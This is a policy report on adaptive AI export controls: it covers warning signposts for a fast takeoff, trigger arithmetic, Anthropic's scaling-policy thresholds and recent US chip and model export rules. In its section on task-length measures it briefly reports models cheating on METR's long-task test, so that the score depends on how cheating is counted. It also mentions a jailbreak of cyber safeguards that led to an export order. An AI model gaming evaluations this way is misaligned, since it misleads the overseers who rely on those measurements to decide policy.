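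The need for a measurable objective may be harder to meet. Haasnoot and colleagues found that their maps work best with one main aim, and that politicians sometimes prefer to keep targets vague. Londoners broadly agree that the city should not flood, but American chip policy has no such agreed aim, and the tipping point for staged exports depends on which aim is chosen. If the aim is revenue, staged exports stop working when buyers begin to leave for other suppliers, but if it is to deny a rival computing power, losing those buyers may be acceptable. Officials would have to state the possible aims, but they could then draw a map for each and see how much the routes overlap, as the Dutch team did for its three groups.

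They would also have to decide who can order the switch. The Environment Agency had years to consult before it moved a deadline, and nobody lost much income when it did. An order to freeze AI exports might cost companies billions of dollars and rest on evidence that experts dispute, and officials might have only weeks to decide. Agreeing on the conditions beforehand would shorten the argument, provided that whoever has to sign the order has accepted them.

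## What could tell a government that it is time to change its AI strategy?

Officials can follow a pathway map only if they can tell when a tipping point is close. For AI exports, AI's contribution to AI research and the length of the tasks AI can complete could warn of a fast takeoff. Rivals' lag behind the frontier and China's output of advanced chips show how quickly other countries are catching up. Foreign adoption shows how well the exporter's technology is spreading. A good signpost would give early warning and be hard to fake, and each of these five measures falls short on at least one of those criteria.

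| Signpost | Who measures it | Latest public value | How late it arrives | How people could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's contribution to AI research | AI companies, and METR with a company's permission | Progress at Anthropic about 1.9 times its earlier rate (October 2026) | About a year | Companies define the measure and redact the evidence |
| Length of tasks AI completes | METR | About a working week (November 2026) | Weeks after testing starts, and never for some models | Models cheat, and companies hold back their best ones |
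| Rivals' lag | Epoch AI | Six or seven months in cybersecurity | As long as the lag itself | Rivals hide strong models or tune weak ones to the tests |
| Chinese output of advanced chips | Outside analysts, intelligence agencies | Low tens of thousands of wafers a month (early 2025) | Perhaps a year | Manufacturers hide or exaggerate production |
| Foreign adoption | Chip sellers, cloud companies | No agreed figure | Months for sales, years for dependence | Sellers count trial projects as customers |

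### Warning signs of a fast takeoff

AI's contribution to research should give the earliest warning, because AI has to speed up research before that research can produce better models. In practice, the warning has been slow to arrive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the faster pace that METR measured at Anthropic dates from October 2025, but METR published its estimate only in November 2026. Part of that delay is unavoidable, because nobody can distinguish a new trend from one lucky release until several more models have come out.

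Watching the models on sale would not have helped much. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. That argument fails only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic's internal tests are also becoming less useful as a warning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

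Task length is easier for outsiders to follow. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR doesn't attempt every model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the recent models without an estimate.

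By mid-2026 METR had too few hard tasks for the measure to work well at long durations. It considered any result above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks were that long. In January, METR (2026) had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the human times for the rest.

eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours on METR's long-task test if METR counted its cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. If a government had planned to change its export policy when a model reached 100 hours, that scoring decision would have determined whether the policy changed. METR (2026) also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

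In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure for METR with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

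Task length could therefore keep rising while a shortage of judgement held back a takeoff, and a trigger based on task length alone would then give a false alarm. Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

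### Signs that rivals are catching up

Analysts usually express a rival's lag in months, and can only calculate it once the rival has matched the leader's earlier score. If the leader reaches a score in January and the best follower matches it in July, analysts learn in July that the lag was six months. If the leader then starts to pull away, the first sign is that the follower doesn't match a newer score on time, and analysts can't distinguish this from a normal lag until six months after the leader reached that score. This signpost is therefore slowest when the lead is growing, which is when a frontier-first government would most like to know.

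Chip production is hard for outsiders to observe, even though it is physical. SMIC may have been selling 7-nanometre-class chips for a year before outsiders could be sure of it in July 2022. One sample is enough to prove that a chip exists, but estimating output requires knowing how many wafers a factory processes and how many chips on each wafer work. A manufacturer that fears sanctions has reason to hide its output, while a government that wants to discourage controls has reason to exaggerate it. Analysts can check production claims against purchases of equipment and materials, or against how badly Chinese firms still want foreign chips, though China's restrictions on the H200 showed that demand for foreign chips is an ambiguous sign.

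Nobody seems to publish an agreed figure for foreign adoption. Chip sales show what a country has bought but not what it uses. A simple program can inflate download counts for open-weight models, and one download may serve a single student or a whole ministry. The best early evidence is probably large contracts and investments, such as Saudi investment in Zhipu. An adoption-first government most wants to know whether customers will stay, and it finds out only when they have a good alternative.

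### How early does a trigger have to be?

A trigger set at the danger level itself is useless if the response takes a year. For a measure that grows exponentially, officials can calculate how much earlier it has to be:

trigger = danger level × 2^(−*L*/*d*)

If a measure doubles every *d* months and the government's lead time is *L* months, the measure doubles *L*/*d* times while the government is responding. The trigger therefore has to be the danger level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*).

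Suppose a government decides that AI becomes dangerous for its export policy when it can complete tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and that its response takes 12 months. (Both numbers are invented.)

| Doubling time | Trigger as a share of the danger level | Trigger in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/2 | 1,000 |
| 7 months | About 0.3 | 610 |
| 4 months | 1/8 | 250 |
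| 2 months | 1/64 | 31 |

A trigger designed for slow progress goes off too late when progress is fast. The actual warning time is the warning time the government needs, *L*, multiplied by the true doubling time and divided by the assumed one. If *L* is 12 months and officials assume a doubling time of 12 months when the true figure is two, they get two months' warning. A smaller error can still halve the warning time. METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A trigger based on that trend would give about six months' warning at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

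The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but in a fast takeoff the doubling time would shrink. A trigger at one eighth of the danger level leaves three doublings. If these take four, three and two months, the government has nine months instead of 12. Any delay in obtaining the measurement counts as part of *L*, so a six-month delay turns a 12-month lead time into 18 months. With a doubling time of four months, the trigger then has to fall from 250 hours to about 88.

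AI can already complete tasks of about 40 hours. An official who expects that length to double every two months would say that the 31-hour trigger has passed and the response should have begun. An official who expects it to double every four months would say that ten or eleven months remain before the response must begin. They agree on the danger level and the lead time but disagree about whether to act today. A government that uses a trigger therefore still has to forecast, but the argument narrows to the doubling time, which people can keep measuring. The doubling time is uncertain, since METR's estimate of the trend changes with the tasks it includes.

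A shorter lead time allows a later trigger. Assuming a four-month doubling time, if preparation cut the lead time from 12 months to four, the trigger would rise from 250 hours to 1,000. Officials could then wait for much better evidence before acting.

### What false alarms cost

Lower triggers give more warning, but AI will also cross them in futures where progress then stalls. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a fast takeoff is beginning, and a signpost detects 80 percent of real takeoffs. In 100 such situations, it would catch 16 of the 20 real takeoffs. If it also gave a false alarm in 10 percent of the other 80, there would be eight false alarms, and 16 of the 24 alarms, or 67 percent, would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 30 percent, there would be 24 false alarms, and only 40 percent of all alarms would be correct.

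Suppose that acting costs 10 and avoids a loss of 20 if the takeoff is real. The government should then act if it is more than 50 percent sure. After an alarm from the more accurate signpost, acting avoids an expected loss of 13.3, which is more than it costs. After an alarm from the less accurate one, acting avoids an expected loss of only 8, so the government would do better to ignore the alarm. Acting on an alarm is worthwhile only if the signpost's false-alarm rate is below 20 percent. Both signposts detect takeoffs equally well, so a government that compared only their detection rates would not see that the less accurate one is no use for this decision.

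Repeated monitoring makes it harder to stay below 20 percent. If officials checked a signpost every three months and each reading had a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, they would have a 72 percent chance of at least one within three years. (This treats the errors as independent, and the true figure would be lower if the same flaw affected every reading.)

Requiring two signposts to agree can reduce false alarms. If both have the less accurate signpost's error rates and their errors are independent, a joint alarm is right 64 percent of the time, which is enough to justify acting. However, the pair catches only 64 percent of real takeoffs, compared with 80 percent for one signpost alone. Independent signposts are also hard to find. Anthropic's statements about its own pace and METR's estimate rest largely on the same internal data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

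A government could also act on weak alarms when the measure is inexpensive. If an action costs 5 and avoids the same loss of 20, a 25 percent chance of takeoff justifies it, and even the less accurate signpost is good enough. After a first alarm, officials might refuse to sign new long-term delivery guarantees but wait for stronger evidence before imposing a full freeze.

### What happened to the AI companies' own triggers

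AI companies have more experience with triggers than governments do. Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, describes the general idea. A developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not. Anthropic had adopted such a policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version defined levels of capability and the protection each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level for which it could not provide adequate protection.

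The triggers changed as the technology approached them. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatically accelerating progress. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is organised around recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, and risk reports with external review. Less than five months later the policy was at version 3.4.

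Under the July version, as Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the "dramatic acceleration" threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This threshold is much more precise than most government triggers are likely to be, but people still could not agree on when Anthropic had met it.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk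 Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

On November 2 Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met it. The next day it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole.

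Almost four months passed between mid-July and that announcement, long enough for task length to double. Uncertainty in the data could explain the delay without any bad faith. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could not establish whether Anthropic was above or below two. Anyone who writes such a trigger has to decide in advance how to treat this uncertainty. METR's figures would set off a rule to act when the upper end of the interval passes two, but not a rule to wait until the lower end does. The first rule produces more false alarms, and the second misses more real changes.

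The words "or expect" in Anthropic's definition serve the same purpose as the lead-time formula, since they let the company act before the evidence is complete. They also make the trigger a matter of Anthropic's own judgement. An outside reviewer can disagree, and METR has done so more than once, but it has no power to declare a threshold crossed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

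Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop either, because in February it had removed its promise to do so. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock-market filing that it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a line in a way that seems harmless, all the leading laboratories will move the line or find a reason to ignore it. Mowshowitz wants them to honour it anyway, because a commitment is worth little if it applies only when the company would have acted without it.

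GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Winter and Bullock describe the state laws as mostly requiring developers to publish the kind of document they were already producing voluntarily. That makes the triggers easier to see, but the companies still control them.

### Thresholds that go out of date

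Governments have mostly preferred thresholds that are easy to measure, such as the computing power or money used to train a model, but these go out of date quickly. The $100 million limit in California's SB 1047 would have been out of date within months of the legislature passing the bill. Winter and Bullock argue that limits on computing power have the same problem, because models that need little of it become much more capable and computing power itself gets cheaper. Better efficiency lets dangerous models fall below the limit, while cheaper computing pushes ordinary models from small firms above it. With a limit on cost, both changes let more capable models fall below.

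Lawmakers could write the decline into the law. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months (an invented rate), a limit that starts at $100 million should fall to about $35 million after a year and $12.5 million after two. But the schedule would be only as good as the assumed rate. Going from $100 million to the $6 million that DeepSeek apparently spent takes four halvings, or almost three years on this schedule, and DeepSeek published its figure in December 2024, a few months after the bill passed. (The comparison is rough, because the $6 million covers only a final training run.)

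Letting a regulator update the number is more flexible, but it does not help if the law measures the wrong thing. The EU's AI Act largely leaves its AI Office to define which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", while the Act itself fixes the model, rather than the company that makes it, as the thing to regulate. Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one, with the obligations that brings. An export rule that counted chips could have the same problem if a rival began renting them abroad.

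Opponents of flexibility also have a reasonable case. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 let officials update the definition of a covered model. Legislators probably added the $100 million limit to assure startups that the law would never apply to them, which an adjustable limit could not have done.

Tests can become outdated, just as limits can. METR's task set was inadequate for the models of mid-2026, and Anthropic's best research tests stopped distinguishing between models at about the same time. If a trigger names one test, the policy needs a way to replace that test, and the people the trigger restrains should not choose the replacement.

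### Should a trigger act by itself?

Reaching a trigger can change a policy automatically, start a review, or simply give leaders one more fact to consider.

| Type | What happens at the threshold | Delay before a decision | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The policy changes unless somebody stops it | None | False alarms take full effect, and others can manipulate the measure |
| Advisory | Officials must review the evidence and recommend a course | Weeks or months | Leaders ignore the recommendation |
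| Discretionary | Nothing, unless leaders decide to act | No limit | Leaders keep postponing |

Officials can use the lead-time formula to work out how much lower to set the trigger to make up for the time a review takes. For a three-month review, they have to set it about 40 percent lower if the measure doubles every four months, and 65 percent lower if it doubles every two.

A good review can be worthwhile despite that drawback. In the false-alarm example, a government that acted on every alarm from the less accurate signpost would lose an average of 0.8 per situation compared with never acting. If reviewers could rule out half of the false alarms without dismissing any real ones, it would gain 0.4. With the more accurate signpost, acting on every alarm gains 0.8 even without a review. An automatic trigger therefore suits an accurate signpost or a cheap action, while a review is most useful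 when the evidence is poor and the action is expensive, if there is time for one.

An export policy could combine an automatic response with an official's decision. Crossing a low threshold might automatically suspend new delivery guarantees for 60 days and require officials to report on the evidence within 30 days. A named official would then decide whether to impose a freeze, and would have to publish the reasons for not imposing one. This limits the damage from a false alarm, because the automatic step is small and temporary. It also prevents the delay from continuing indefinitely.

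### What would make a government keep to a trigger?

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains why organisations avoid firm triggers. Triggers expose uncomfortable trade-offs and reduce managers' freedom to respond to competitors, and vagueness helps when bargaining with regulators. When organisations do set triggers, false alarms make them less credible and create pressure to relax them. Mengesha is writing mainly about companies, but ministers have similar reasons to avoid commitments.

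Leaving a threshold vague can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it and understood the stakes. A published trigger could help allied governments act together, since each would know when to expect the others to move.

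Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their if-then plans in advance, including the threshold, the action and the resources set aside for it. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own threshold was crossed. Nobody has tried this for AI. Bonds would work poorly for a national government, which would in effect be paying the fine to itself. A legislature could make the commitment more binding by making suspension of exports the legal default once the threshold is crossed, so a president who wanted exports to continue would have to ask for permission. The legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to vote to do so in public.

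Independent access to the evidence matters at least as much, because outsiders cannot hold a government to a trigger unless they know that the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic declared its threshold met less than a week after METR published its findings. The review may not have caused the declaration, since the company had warned investors three days before METR published. But those warnings appeared in a prospectus, where misleading statements carry legal liability, and they disclosed more than the public risk report in August. Penalties for false reporting might therefore improve a government's signposts at little cost.

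Anthropic's experience also suggests that obligations to report last longer than promises to pause. The company dropped its promise to pause after almost two and a half years, less than nine months before it announced that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. It continued its risk reports and outside reviews, which produced most of what the public now knows about the acceleration. One company under heavy competition is weak evidence about governments, but a government that attached only a drastic response to its trigger would face the same temptation to move the threshold just as AI approached it.

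## Which US export measures keep choices open, and which close them?

US officials have changed the rules on AI exports so often since January 2025 that it is now fairly clear what a government can do in a day and what it can't undo. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, made most of the changes. Its recent documents call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", now the official US term.

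### A worldwide rule that nobody had to obey

The most ambitious measure was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it in its last week in office. The rule tightened controls on advanced chips worldwide and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, a large middle group faced limits, and arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred from buying them.

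Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, explain how the limits worked. A company in the middle group could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips a year without a licence. Each country could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Cloud companies that met strict security standards could exceed these caps, but in much of the world they could not build the very largest data centres, though the size limit rose each year.

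This was an option to expand, because officials could start small in most of the world and allow more, up to the doubled cap, once a partner had agreed to American terms. The rule was also easy to drop early, because most of its requirements were delayed. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some security duties. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the decision came amid protests from industry and partner governments. India and Israel had both complained about being left out of the top group.

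Dropping the rule still had drawbacks. BIS promised a replacement and did not formally delete the old text until November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure for 18 months which parts still applied, because some parts had only restated earlier guidance. Chips exported in those months are still abroad. The deletion also removed the export classification for model weights, so a government that wanted to restrict exports of weights would have to write a new one.

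### Chips for China, one licence at a time

The government changed the export terms for Nvidia's H20 chip three times in 2025, and in January 2026 it eased the rules for a better chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed that it would refuse sales of the H200 and anything less powerful to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now judges each application on its merits. The change took effect on the day of publication, without advance notice or public comment, because the law on export controls exempts BIS from both requirements.

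The rule attaches many conditions. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, that the buyer is not a military user, and that the buyer screens its own customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement before passing on models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application.

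One condition caps a company's total exports of a chip to China at half of what it has shipped to American customers since the chip's launch. A company that had sold 400,000 at home could send 200,000 to China. When American buyers move on to newer models, the home total stops growing and so does the allowance, without anyone revising the rule. This is a good way to keep a relative lead, but it would not help in a fast takeoff, when the government might decide that the 200,000 chips already in China were too many.

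BIS can easily stop a chip before it leaves. It can refuse the next application, or withdraw a testing laboratory's approval "at any time and for any reason", which suspends case-by-case review for every exporter using that laboratory until they find another. After a chip arrives, the conditions depend on the Chinese buyer keeping its promises and on American officials finding out if it doesn't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the policy is ambiguous and hard to enforce. The Chinese government limited the number of H200s more than any American condition did, by discouraging its own laboratories from buying them.

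BIS said the change was necessary to secure the national-security benefits of American leadership in AI. Officials could have given the same reason for keeping the ban, so readers can't tell from it what would change their minds. The rule has no expiry or review date.

### Switching off a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, BIS ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The stated reason was a possible "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call the order the first US use of export controls on an AI model instead of chips. (The Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights, but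 nobody enforced it.) By July 1, the government had reversed its ban on Fable 5 and extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

No other measure took effect so fast or ended so soon. In mechanical terms, access to a hosted model worked almost perfectly as an option to abandon, because the weights never left Anthropic's computers and the company could turn the service off and on again. The order was disruptive because nobody had prepared for it, so a measure aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans. If Anthropic had already checked its customers' identities, it could have kept serving American users and perhaps low-risk foreign ones.

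Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that such a ban shuts out most of the laboratories' engineers, since up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading ones were born abroad. Some of those people are now American citizens, so this overstates the effect, but the ban would still have removed many of the staff best able to repair a faulty safeguard. Both oppose export controls on models, and they think the damage to foreign customers' trust will outlast the order. They describe no published test that customers could have used to tell when access would return.

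### Rented chips and five more countries

For years, Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in other countries. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a January 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014, then narrowed the gap in November 2026 with its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

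Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. "Significant" means more than 12 million points on the official scale of processing performance. That equals about 570 chips at the top of the range that the January rule opened to China, which is few by the standards of the leading laboratories. The limit applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between sites. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

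For an exporter who wants to keep options open, the most useful part of the control is that it still applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre abroad takes on large Chinese customers two years after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. BIS cannot take back chips from an operator who ignores this requirement, but it can block further exports to that operator.

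The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States do not need these licences if the exporter reports the transaction. That exemption probably steers business in the five countries towards data centres run by American companies, which the US government can influence more easily than local ones.

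BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. It is an "interim final" rule, which an agency puts into force before taking comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. Agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The gap was not new, however. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, saying that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said that progress in cloud computing had made it easier for companies to get around existing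 restrictions, and that they wanted to stop this. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia days earlier and has since been reinstated. The rule is 132 pages long, so the scandal may have affected its timing but is very unlikely to have been its origin.

The announcement also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) cites a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS receives the licence applications, so it has the best view of who is buying what, but it apparently did not decide when to act.

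### Selling the whole package

On the day BIS filed the remote-access rule, the Commerce Department named 33 groups of companies that will sell American AI abroad with the government's help. They are part of the American AI Exports Program, which carries out an executive order on promoting the American "technology stack", from chips and data to models, security and applications. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a menu of the groups' packages. Chosen packages get faster export-control reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal finance. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with single deals that do not cover the full stack.

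This kind of design suits a government that wants a growth option, since one sale covers a country's chips, cloud services and applications together. But an American freeze would badly hurt a buyer that depends on an American package at every level, so each sale makes stopping diplomatically harder. Faster reviews also leave officials less time to notice a bad customer.

Selection commits the government to little so far. EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia Among More Than Two Dozen* (2026) reports that a federal notice makes any assistance conditional. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft rather than approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. Their concern is justified in option terms, because if a company would have made the sale without help, the country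 already had the growth option and the government gave up some scrutiny without gaining a new one.

A single agreement can commit far more than the programme does. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says that a deal in November will allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars. How many choices it closes depends on who will run the data centres, how deliveries are spaced and whether Washington can suspend them under the licences.

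### Which exports can a government take back?

Any administration can repeal an export rule, but the goods exported while it is in force are a lasting commitment. Some forms of export are much easier to stop than others.

| Form of export, most reversible first | What the exporter can still stop | What it cannot recover |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | All further use, within hours | Answers already given, including any that a rival used to train an imitation |
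| Rented computing abroad | The customer's access, if a cooperative company runs the site | Models already trained there, and the building if the host government seizes it |
| Chips under licence conditions | Undelivered chips and future sales | Chips already delivered, unless the buyer cooperates |
| Chips sold outright | Future sales | Everything delivered |

Hosted access comes first because the customer receives only the model's output. Renting chips for training is much closer to a sale than renting them for everyday use, because a laboratory that trains a model keeps the finished weights when the rental ends. A hospital that rents the same chips to run somebody else's model keeps nothing. The exporter also has less control if a foreign company, such as a Malaysian one, owns the data centre. The exporter then cannot cut off access itself and relies on the owner to obey the licence, which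 puts the arrangement nearer the third row.

Even chips sold outright lose some of their importance as newer ones make them less competitive. That is a reasonable argument for selling old generations if AI progress is slow, but a nine-month takeoff would be over before the chips lost much of their importance.

Licences are more useful when chips are delivered in stages, because officials can stop the later deliveries. In an invented example, an exporter promises a partner 120,000 chips over 24 months, at 5,000 a month. If officials stop deliveries after ten months, they withhold 70,000 chips, or 58 percent. They could withhold none if the exporter had shipped the whole order at the start, while an American company that kept the chips and rented them out could cut off access to all 120,000. In the earlier example of selling now or waiting a year, the power to avoid half the loss raised the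 value of a sale from 2 to 5. Stopping this staged contract after ten months would avoid slightly more than half the loss if the damage were proportional to the chips delivered.

For years BIS had clear authority over chip shipments, which it could not reverse, but doubtful authority over rentals and hosted software, which it could have stopped at any time. Under its old opinions, a foreigner who used software on an American server without downloading any of it was not receiving an export. The June order is hard to reconcile with that view. IAPS's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that existing controls do not clearly cover computing rented through the cloud, a question the bill would settle. The House passed the bill in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The November rule avoids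 part of the problem by regulating the chips in the data centre rather than the rental. Until Congress acts, a court could find that BIS has less power over the most reversible exports than it has assumed.

### A day to sign, years to build

Export measures can take legal effect very quickly when officials want them to. The June order took effect within hours, the January rule on the day of publication and the November rule in three days. The Diffusion Rule allowed 120 days because officials chose to give companies time to prepare. A government following a pathway map for AI exports could therefore order a freeze almost at once, as long as it has clear authority and knows whom to order.

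Other delays are much longer. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to plan, supply with power and build. Commercial agreements are slow too. Microsoft waited a long time to supply G42, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that the Biden administration never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. The Exports Program had 78 applications by July 2026 but didn't make its first selections until November, when none of the winners had yet signed a customer through it. Officials can stop exports in a day, but a decision to compete for the world's customers might take two or three years to produce working data centres. If the rival's chips improve faster than expected, it will be too late to start then.

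Officials also need time to decide, and in the US this has taken the longest. Four years passed between the first broad chip controls and the rule on renting the same chips abroad. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in May 2025 that the administration seemed ready to impose controls on Malaysia and Thailand, which had become centres of smuggling. It did so 18 months later. They also predicted that smugglers would then move elsewhere, perhaps to Latin America, and the November rule already includes Brazil.

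In the contract for 120,000 chips, cutting the legal step from a month to a day would let the government withhold 5,000 more chips, about 4 percent of the order. Recognising the danger and agreeing on a response six months sooner would let it withhold 30,000 more, or 25 percent. A government in this position would gain more from investigators and an established procedure for responding than from a faster legal step.

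It would also need enough staff to run the system. According to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), officials received three times as many applications as they had expected, and warned that the Commerce and State departments were short of staff. The November rule adds licences for five countries and a 90-day deadline for existing data centres. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security had to remind exporters that they need a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign branches, a requirement that dated from November 2023. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that too many applications could produce a logjam in which the government stops exports by accident. Exports would then freeze without a trigger, and trusted partners would probably be hit as hard as anyone.

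### Does a run of reversals amount to adaptive policy?

The American texts contain a few elements of an adaptive plan, with its signposts and triggers stated in advance.

| Measure | What officials watch | Stated condition for changing the policy | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Chips per company and per country | The calendar, or an agreement with a partner government | Comments until May 2025 |
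| H200 rule, January 2026 | American sales, shipment tests, buyers' security | None | None |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | The models' safeguards | None reported | None reported |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Countries that tolerate evasion | Officials' judgement | Comments until January 2027 |

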